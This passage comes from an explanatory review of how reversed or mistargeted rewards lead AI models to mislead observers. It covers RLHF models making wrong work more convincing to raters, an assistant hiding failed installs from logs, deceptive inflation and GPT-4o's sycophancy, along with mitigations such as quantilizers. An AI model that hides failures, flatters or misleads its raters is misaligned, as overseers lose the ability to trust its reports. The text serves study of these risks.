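With the order reversed, the student did little better than a coin toss when the teacher explained 60% of the questions. The order made almost no difference when the teacher explained every question, so a test without a limit on explanations would not have revealed the error.

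The reversed teacher explained each question as well as it could and did not lie, but it chose the questions on which its explanations were likely to mislead the student.

In a separate test, Saha and colleagues gave the teacher false explanations to imitate but kept the normal order. The student scored between 0.2 and 3.2 points lower than with an honest teacher. At 60%, it still scored 68.7, about ten points more than without help. In this setup, explaining the wrong questions did far more harm than imitating false explanations.

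### Rewards based on a reader's or listener's beliefs

A year later, in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with a reward based directly on what a reader would believe. The model, based on Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader then uses the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer to a question. The reward is the log score, ln P(correct answer).

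Human readers would have been too slow for training, so two networks stood in for them. One lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and the other gives each answer a probability. Because these probabilities may not add up to 1, the researchers added a correction:

R = ln P(correct answer) − λ · | 1 − sum of all the probabilities |

Training also used a KL penalty. The trained model learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that…". Human readers were told to ignore what they already knew. The probabilities they gave matched how often they were right more closely than those from readers of a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate.

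Band and colleagues' main experiments use only the correct sign, but we can work out what a reversal would favour. Suppose a bug reverses only the log term. If a paragraph never mentions the correct answer, that answer gets a probability of zero and the reward is infinite, unless the program replaces zero with a small number. With 0.001, for example, the reward is 6.9. A paragraph that suggests no answer receives a penalty of λ because its probabilities add up to 0. A paragraph that confidently states a single wrong answer avoids this penalty, so the reversed model would do best by writing confident falsehoods.

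If the bug also reverses the correction, the model gains λ for every unit by which the sum differs from 1. When a paragraph presents three incompatible wrong answers as certain, the sum is 3 and the model gains 2λ. A human reader would probably notice the contradiction, so this error would be easier to detect than a reversal of the log term alone.

The effect of the training carried over from the two networks to people. The effect of reversed training might carry over too, since the networks would be equally good at predicting which paragraphs mislead. Only a test could confirm this, because optimization might find paragraphs that fool the networks but not people.

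Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, moved from single paragraphs to conversations. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house with five features, such as a garage. Both are language models. The researchers measure how far the conversation moves the buyer's beliefs from the truth:

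belief misalignment = ( D(end) − D(start) ) ÷ n

D is the sum of the differences between the buyer's probability for each feature and the truth, which is 1 if the house has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and n is the number of things the seller says.

Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 for every feature, so D is 2.5. A seller who uses five turns to move every belief to within 0.1 of the truth lowers D to 0.5 and scores −0.4. A seller who lies about every feature to a trusting buyer raises D to 4.5 and scores +0.4. A seller who talks about something else scores 0. The score rises as the buyer's beliefs move away from the truth, so a reward for correct beliefs needs a minus sign in front of the formula.

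Abdulhai and colleagues also tested an older measure, *deceptive regret*, which adds up all changes in the buyer's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it. The honest seller and the liar in the example would have the same regret. A penalty on regret would favour a seller who says nothing useful, and a reward for it would be the same for truths and lies, so neither would make the seller honest. Regret still had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings of how deceptive the conversations were, compared with 0.79 for belief misalignment, so a fairly good match with human ratings does not show that a measure is safe to use as a reward.

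The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B as a seller with a penalty on belief misalignment. Misalignment, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 to 0.11. Average success at the sales task fell from 0.52 to 0.40, though both figures varied widely between conversations. A caption describes this training as using "belief misalignment as reward". A programmer who took that phrase literally would train the seller to mislead, but the drop in misalignment shows that the researchers' program had the right sign.

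In their main experiments, Abdulhai and colleagues made models up to 31% more deceptive by telling them to deceive, without changing the reward. But instructions are an unreliable guide to what a reversed reward would do, because models sometimes respond to them in unexpected ways. In the house task, for example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's misalignment rose from 0.67 without special instructions to 0.75 when it was told to be truthful.

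Leaving the belief term out of the reward did not make the seller much more deceptive. Using a training method called KTO, the researchers rewarded one seller only for success at the task and another only for low misalignment. The first seller's misalignment ended at 0.44, close to the untrained model's, and the second's at 0.28. Reversing the belief term could have a much larger effect, because it would reward deception directly.

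### When rewarding wrong answers improves a model

Some language models have improved when researchers rewarded them for wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics models, with rewards that were random, incorrect, or based only on the answer's format. The models' test results improved substantially in each case. The experiment rewarded answers rather than an observer's beliefs, but it casts doubt on the idea that reversing a reward reliably reverses behaviour.

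According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the 7B model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

One proposed reason why random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math's mathematics is the limit that training programs place on each update. PPO and related methods typically stop rewarding a change once a token's probability has grown by a factor of about 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, while one with a probability of 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so this difference may favour whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math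 tends to reason in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics. On this account, the training strengthened this habit, and the content of the reward hardly mattered.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* studies how training with false rewards might lead a model to recall memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. Memorization would explain why the gains nearly vanished on a newer test. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study in which only correct rewards produced stable gains on uncontaminated problems.

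Neither explanation accounts for everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that the limit on updates mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Other researchers calculate that the bias this limit introduces is too small to teach a model anything, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found gains outside that family. The study replaced the questions with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigned rewards by coin toss. The accuracy of one version of OLMo-2 on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model couldn't have memorized answers to random tokens, so the training probably brought out an ability it already had. The results were very different without the instruction.

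Rewarding wrong answers may fail to make a model worse for another reason. Many training methods generate several answers to a question and reward each one relative to the group's average. If the answer key contains a particular wrong number and none of the model's answers match it, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. If one does match, training makes everything in that answer more likely, including the layout and the correct steps before the mistake.

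A sign error is different because it rewards every wrong answer, and a model can easily find one. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover was also rewarded for any wrong answer that the verifier accepted, and it soon gave wrong answers more than 90% of the time. The prover was also instructed to make mistakes and came from a different family of models, so we can't say which difference mattered most.

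The Qwen results weaken the claim that a reversed reward always reverses behaviour. They also show why such errors can be hard to find. An engineer who accidentally rewarded wrong answers and saw test scores rise by 20 points would take this as proof that the reward was correct. If a belief objective had the same error, the model might keep giving readers true answers for a while, and the error could go unnoticed until longer training or a different model revealed it.

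### Objectives that are wrong only some of the time

The researchers in these experiments chose their rewards deliberately and usually applied a reversal to every case, whereas an accidental error may affect only some cases, for example if an answer key contains mistakes. The observers of the reversed agents were programs, except in Kirchner and colleagues' small study.

Suppose an answer key for yes-or-no questions is wrong for a random share ε of them, and each answer that matches the key earns 1. A correct answer then earns 1 − ε on average and a wrong one earns ε, so the advantage of being right is 1 − 2ε. With 10% of the key wrong, the advantage is 0.8, and with 30% wrong it is 0.4. The objective reverses, and trains the agent to mislead, only when more than half of the key is wrong. Smaller shares of random errors make learning slower or less reliable.

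Saha and colleagues ran a test of this kind in which the teacher did not know the correct answers and used its own answers to estimate the benefit of each explanation. The teacher Flan-T5-XL answers about 68% of the questions correctly, so the target was wrong for about a third of them. When it explained 40% of the questions, the student still gained 3.9 points over having no help, compared with 12.8 points when the teacher knew the answers. When the teacher was LLaMA-65B, which is right about 78% of the time, the gain for a smaller LLaMA student fell less, from 9.0 to 6.3 points.

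The damage can be greater if the agent's own answers determine the target during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes models trained to agree with the majority of their own answers. Their performance improved at first, then collapsed. Before the collapse, the majority answers became less accurate because each wrong majority made the same mistake more common in the next round. When the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority answers, performance remained stable. An agent that trains on its own estimate of the truth could turn a small target error into a large one in the same way.

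Errors that always affect the same cases are more dangerous than random ones because an agent can learn them as a rule. However, *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the kind of answer that triggers it. A more capable model may therefore start to mislead people under an objective that seemed harmless with its predecessor.

A single wrong entry in Abdulhai and colleagues' list of house features would be such an error. If the list said that the house has a garage when it doesn't, a seller that optimized this objective perfectly would inform the buyer about the other four features and convince the buyer that there is a garage. With the numbers from the earlier example, the program would calculate a final distance from the truth of 0.5, but the real distance would be 1.3. That is still well below the starting distance of 2.5, so even an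 independent test of the buyer's average accuracy would show an improvement, and only a check of each feature would reveal the false belief.

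## When the reward is a favourable belief instead of a correct one

A company that trains an assistant on people's ratings wants those people to judge the work correctly, but it can rarely measure whether they do, so it records whether they approve. The assistant is then rewarded when raters believe its work is good, even if they are wrong. This target error can occur without a bug in the code. It differs from a reward for certainty because only favourable beliefs are rewarded.

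Suppose a task either succeeds or fails, and b is the probability of success that a rater assigns after looking at the result.

| Reward for | If the task succeeded | If the task failed |
|---|---|---|
| A correct belief | b | 1 − b |
| A favourable belief | b | b |

Rewarding a favourable belief is the same as rewarding a correct one after a success. After a failure, any gain in one reward is an equal loss in the other, so rewarding approval is like rewarding correct beliefs with a sign error that affects only failures.

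The error does no harm when the rater can check everything, because b is then 1 after every success and 0 after every failure, and the assistant can earn more approval only by succeeding more often. When the rater sees only part of the work, the assistant can also earn approval by making failures look like successes.

### An error that never reaches the log

Suppose an assistant runs an install command that works 60% of the time. The command prints nothing when it works and an error message when it fails. The rater reads only the log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it. The rater knows how often the command works and thinks the assistant hides one failure in ten. By Bayes' rule, a rater who sees an empty log should believe the command worked with probability 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 0.94.

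| What happened | What the log shows | Rater's belief in success | Reward for a favourable belief | Reward for a correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Failure, left visible | An error | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failure, hidden | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

An assistant that leaves its errors visible gets an average approval of 0.56, and one that hides them all gets 0.94, even though they succeed equally often. Hiding the errors lowers the average probability that the rater gives to the truth from 0.96 to 0.59.

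Suspicion alone doesn't remove the incentive to hide errors. A rater who expects the assistant to hide every failure still puts the chance of success at 60% when the log is empty, which is better than the zero for a visible error. Hiding stops raising the average reward only if the rater's suspicion depends on how often that assistant hides errors. An assistant known never to hide them would then get full approval for each success and none for each failure, averaging 0.6, which is what an assistant known to hide them all would get every time. Raters seldom know a model that well during training.

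### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They compare J, the true average value of a policy (a way of behaving), with J_obs, the value a rater would estimate from what the rater can see. They show that standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

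A rater may overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J, so it gives up too much true return to correct the rater's underestimate. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

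Their main theorem is that when RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation. The favoured policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which can happen only if E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. We can set the extra penalty for hiding a failure at 1 point. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability that it hid a failure.

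| Chance that CUDA installs | Rater's suspicion | Assistant's choice | True average value | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Try, leave errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Try, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Try, leave errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Try, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −4.4 |

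When CUDA has an even chance of installing, training favours hiding errors, although leaving them visible is worth more. When the chance is only 0.1, the assistant should stop. But the rater is so suspicious that they mistake stopping for concealment, so training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail. This failure is called overjustification, and it shows that a very suspicious rater can also make the assistant worse.

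Hiding scores higher than a visible attempt when the rater's suspicion is below 5 ÷ (5 + the penalty for hiding), which is 0.83 here. With no penalty, the threshold would be 1. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the trained assistant switched behaviour at exactly the predicted threshold.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that raters compare two results by their expected value and are more likely to choose the better-looking one as the difference grows. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened. They expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad, but the proof doesn't cover this. The theorem identifies the kind of failure that occurs when training goes wrong, but not how often this happens.

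### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this failure in experiments with people. In their reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own tests.

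The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They didn't tell the raters whether a piece of work came from the model before or after RLHF.

Training used automatic substitutes for raters. For reading, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple. The rule therefore gave the model a direct incentive to exploit a weakness the researchers had already seen in people.

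| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong work that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the specific reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's wrong answers became more convincing.

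Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters hadn't become lazy. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model also tended to write tangled code whose logic raters couldn't follow, which left them dependent on their tests.

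Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness then rose, and raters accepted wrong work much less often than after training on the substitute rewards. This suggests that the choice of target, rather than reinforcement learning as such, caused the problem.

The evidence about how confident raters were in their wrong judgments is less reliable. On the reading task, more raters accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence after RLHF. But the researchers set payments to discourage 50% answers, and they warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. On the programming task, a correct judgment with full confidence paid $9 and a wrong one paid $1. A rater who was guessing would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, but only $2 by admitting doubt.

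### Did the models have a chance to be right?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect. They found that the program cut each passage off after 482 tokens, although the passages average about 5,000. By their estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, the model can increase its reward only by sounding more convincing.

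When Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, had it reason step by step, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Another run kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the passages short again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage mattered, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This conflicts with the paper's summary, which attributes the original result entirely to the missing text. It suggests that the result also depended on the older model or on how it answered.

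Wen and colleagues reply in the LessWrong forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training programs often shorten texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. This imitation is rather extreme, since their own human raters had three minutes with the passage and the reward model never saw it.

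The criticism greatly weakens the reading experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their criticism doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers. They also tested only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

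*Machine Bullshit* (2025) estimates how much each of four misleading habits harmed users' decisions in a marketplace task, before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, paltering (misleading people with true statements) was about as harmful as making unverified claims. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, weasel words became less misleading, and the effect of empty rhetoric didn't change significantly. These are statistical associations, but the result for paltering matters for oversight because a rater who checks such an answer sentence by sentence will find nothing false.

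### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

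The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

A slight preference for flattery can have a large effect, because training amplifies it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can tilt a reward and change a model's behaviour. The formula for the best model under a KL penalty shows how large the effect can be. In an invented example, raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 60% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A reward model that fits these choices gives the flattering answer an advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With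 a penalty weight β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(ln 1.5/0.1), or about 58. If the starting model flattered 10% of the time, the trained one would do so 86% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published the corresponding figures for GPT‑4o.

The case shows that an approval signal can look good while a model gets worse by its maker's own standards, but it provides much less evidence about beliefs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting evaluators' quirks to look preferable without improving. This covers both pleasing people and convincing them. However, a user may enjoy a compliment without believing it, and a thumbs-up doesn't record whether they believed it. A model that validates someone's doubts could well strengthen a false belief, but OpenAI's accounts contain no measurements of what users believed before and after.

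The flattery was also obvious enough that OpenAI recognized the problem within days. The wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study would be much harder to notice, because each one looked correct to the person checking it.

### How this differs from a sign error

In the installation example, an assistant with a full sign error in its reward for correct beliefs would hide every failure and print a false error message after every success. If the rater believed those messages, average approval would fall to 0.38, below the 0.56 for an honest assistant. An assistant rewarded for approval has no reason to disguise its successes, and its approval rises to 0.94. Anyone who watched the ratings would therefore suspect the assistant with the sign error and think the other was performing well.

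Rewarding approval also does only partial harm, depending on how often the model fails and how many of those failures the rater can't see. A model that rarely fails on easy tasks may seem perfectly honest and then mislead people on harder ones, where it fails more often and they can check less of its work.

A deliberately reversed agent may not be a good guide to the inner workings of a model rewarded for producing favourable beliefs. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, on two models. It was nearly perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had trained to write such code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance on code from their own RLHF model.

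### Would better-informed raters solve the problem?

If raters' blind spots cause the harm, showing raters more should reduce it. Lang and colleagues' model of choice supports this in the ideal case, where a rater who sees everything reveals the true value of every outcome, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Chandna and colleagues' experiment also supports it, since accuracy rose well above chance only when the model and its judge had the whole passage.

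A partial improvement in the rater's information may not change what the assistant learns unless the rater also penalizes concealment. Suppose the rater in the installation example investigates and discovers 90% of hidden failures, but still gives an empty log 0.94 when they find nothing. A hidden failure then earns 0.09 on average, a tenth of what it earned before. A visible failure still earns nothing, so hiding remains the better choice. If the rater also deducts 1 point for each concealment they discover, hiding earns less than showing the failure once they discover more than 48% of hidden failures.

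People need time to use the evidence they can access. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could read and run the entire program, but their error rate still rose by 14 percentage points. The researchers didn't vary the programmers' skill or time limits, so we don't know how much more skill or time would have prevented the increase.

Engineers could instead correct for what the rater can't see, but Lang and colleagues prove that this doesn't always work. In the CUDA example, the log of a success looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. So even someone who knows exactly what the rater sees and believes can't infer from the rater's choices how much they would mind a success with the messages switched off. In simulations of four cases, a program that accounted for the rater's limited view found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute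 one of those successes to luck.

A company may also have well-informed raters but not act on their judgment. Before the GPT‑4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released the update.

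## Designs meant to limit the damage of a reversal

Engineers can choose designs that do less harm if testing misses a reversed objective. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) considers the extreme case of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to reshape the world according to its objective.

### Staying away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky argues that an AGI's design should be far from any design that could lead to something worse than everyone's quick death. If the program contained V, an exact formula for everything people value, it would specify the worst outcome as well as the best, because V ranks all outcomes. A single sign error could then make the AGI pursue −V instead of V. Including V would also expose the AGI to blackmail, because the most effective threat against it would be the outcome V ranks lowest.

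He doesn't think designers can keep this distance from every disaster. Anything powerful enough to save the world is one error away from something that destroys it, just as a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is close to one that gives −34. Engineers can only try to prevent such errors. But an AGI would bring about a fate worse than death only if its objective singled that fate out, so designers can stay well away from it.

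One apparent remedy is to add a term W to the AGI's original objective V, so that the whole objective, U = V + W, ranks some harmless event as the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the AGI fills the universe with these sheets. Everyone would still die, but nothing worse would happen.

Each additional sheet of paper has to lower W by more than the same resources would lower V if used to cause suffering. Suppose a reversed AGI has 100 units of resources, a sheet takes one unit to make, and each unit used to cause suffering lowers V by 1. If every sheet lowers W by 10, the AGI uses all its resources to make paper. If only the first sheet lowers W, even by 1,000, the AGI makes one sheet and uses the other 99 units to cause suffering.

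Yudkowsky rejects the simple version because an AGI that can build its own successor would leave W out of the successor's objective. A correctly working AGI would try to prevent the sheets, and the only reason anyone might make them is that its objective mentions them. As a patch, he suggests choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, so that removing W would not prevent it. The weight of W would also have to be small enough that the AGI spends little effort on prevention, which is hard to combine with a W large enough to absorb a reversal.

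He prefers to leave descriptions of the worst outcomes out of the program. An early AGI would have a limited task and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved, so it wouldn't need a description of terrible effects to avoid them. If it learned from examples labelled by people, they would give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing the sign of such an objective could still kill everyone, but the program would not contain the information needed to find something worse. This approach rules out giving an early AGI the general goal of learning human values.

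### Two objections from 2020

In a 2020 online discussion, participants noticed that W protects only against a reversal of the whole sum. If an error reverses V alone, the objective becomes −V + W. The AGI then avoids the sheets of paper, as intended, and pursues the worst outcome under V. This could happen if V came from a separately trained reward model and someone reversed only that model's training.

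The participants disagreed about whether such an error would last. One argued that a reversal is easier to notice than most faults, so the developers would probably catch an obvious sign bug before deployment. Others replied that careful teams with automated tests still have disasters, and that a powerful system might do harm during training. Someone could also introduce the error after deployment, for example by changing the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating every program that reads it.

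Nobody in the discussion had data on how often this happens. The 2019 run supports both sides, since the fault was obvious in the output but the researchers were asleep. It is harder to argue that a reversed belief objective would be caught early, because a misled observer may see nothing wrong.

Another proposal in the discussion makes the sign irrelevant. The agent gets a switch, X, that it can set to +1 or −1, and its objective is X · U, where U lies between 0 and 1. A program that maximizes the product sets X to +1 and one that minimizes it sets X to −1, but both make U as large as possible.

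In the five-move example, with P(A) as U, the robot makes the clear move a in both cases. But the condition on U is essential. The log score is never positive, so a program that maximized X · ln P(A) would set X to −1 and choose w. The safeguard would then make the robot mislead people even without a sign error in the code. The switch also doesn't help if a programmer enters 1 − P(A) instead of P(A), because that value is still between 0 and 1 but rewards lowering P(A).

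### Why an informative agent can't leave out the truth

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss belief objectives, so applying his principle to them is an extrapolation. His preferred answer works poorly for them. A program can avoid causing suffering without containing a description of the worst suffering, but to deliberately lead an observer to the truth, a robot needs both the truth in its program and a model of how the observer interprets its movements. It needs the same two things to mislead the observer, so removing them would prevent deception only by making the robot unable to inform.

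A simpler device can signal the truth without optimizing its effect on an observer. For example, a lamp could light up next to the bottle that the arm is about to take. A wiring fault might light the wrong lamp, but no program would be searching for the most convincing false signal. The drawback is that this design can't adapt the signal to the observer.

The term W may work better for a robot arm than for an AGI, because a motion planner doesn't build its own successor. Suppose an engineer adds a sixth move, folding up and stopping, with a value of −10. A correct planner never chooses it, since the other moves have values between 0 and 1. If a sign error reverses the whole objective, folding up has a value of +10, so the planner chooses it, the arm stops working, and someone comes to look at it.

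The harmless act has to replace the misleading one. If the engineer had instead attached the −10 to switching on a red warning light, a reversed robot would switch on the light and also make move w. As in the 2020 objection, a sign error in P(A) alone would make the arm mislead people and never fold up.

### Scores that make a false belief no better than ignorance

Bounded scores limit what a reversed planner can gain, so a penalty for effort soon outweighs it. An engineer can go further by giving all bad beliefs the same score, much as Yudkowsky would give all terrible outcomes one label. Suppose the robot's reward is the larger of P(A) and the prior, 0.33. Moves s, b, c and w then all score 0.33, and only a scores more. A robot with a sign error gains nothing by creating a false belief instead of leaving the observer ignorant, so it makes whichever of the four moves takes the least effort.

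This change has a drawback even when the sign is right. If an obstacle blocks move a, the robot is indifferent between s, which gives the observer no information, and b, which makes the observer 80% sure of a falsehood. The change also doesn't protect against a target error, because a robot rewarded for the observer's belief in B still chooses b.

Reversing the sign of a mutual information objective also does only mild damage, since an agent that minimizes mutual information reveals nothing about its goal. But with the correct sign, the objective rewards consistent lies as much as the truth. An engineer who chose it to limit the damage of a rare sign error would give up some protection against deception in normal operation.

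### Quantilizers

Another approach limits how strongly the agent optimizes, whatever its objective. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed agents called quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as how often a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the top share q of the distribution, and picks from that share at random. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base behaviour, and as q approaches zero, it behaves more like an ordinary maximizer.

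Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) is the harm it does (never negative), then

Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

The quantilizer's average harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour. This limit doesn't depend on the ranking, so it holds even if a sign error reverses the ranking. If the base behaviour misleads observers 1% of the time and q is 0.1, the quantilizer misleads them at most 10% of the time.

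In the five-move example, we can set q to 0.5 and let the base be the normal behaviour of a robot that wants A. Moves b, c and w count as misleading.

| Agent | a | s | b | c | w | Chance of misleading the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base behaviour | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, correct objective | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, sign error | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
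| Quantilizer, target B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Maximizer, sign error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sign error doubles the chance of misleading the observer, the maximum increase possible with q = 0.5. With q = 0.1, the limit would give no protection. The base behaviour is misleading 20% of the time, so a sign error would leave only misleading moves in the selected share. The limit is useful only when q is larger than the base rate of harm.

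The guarantee also depends on a trustworthy base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to a person picking at random from a large heap of apples containing one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For a robot arm, recordings of people reaching for objects might work, since people rarely feint when they pick up a bottle. Recordings of the robot's own movements would be a poor choice because they may contain the error that the quantilizer is supposed to limit.

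Repeated choices weaken the limit. If a robot quantilizes each of ten steps with q = 0.5, it can make a particular path up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing once over whole paths with the same q keeps the factor at 2. MIRI also warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when common actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

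Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives, though none of the flaws was a sign error. In one task, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line but earned reward for moving to the right. The ordinary optimizer stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so the optimizer learned to fall over. In the third, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers and scored points indefinitely.

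The quantilizers did better than the optimizers on all three tasks by the measure the designer cared about. But an agent that imitated the human demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers at driving and pinball. A quantilizer did substantially better than imitation only at hopping, with q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey notes that a real quantilizer learns from a sample of demonstrations and only approximates the behaviour in the proof, so its results may fall short of the guarantee.

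*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of weaker optimization in general because it restricts all of an agent's planning. The paper predicts a significant loss of performance and doesn't expect the benefit to justify it. The loss depends on how unusual the best behaviour is. In the five-move example there is no loss, because the clearest move is also the most common. A robot that relied on exaggerated bulges in its path to show its goal would lose more, because people rarely reach for things that way.

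### The limit from a KL penalty

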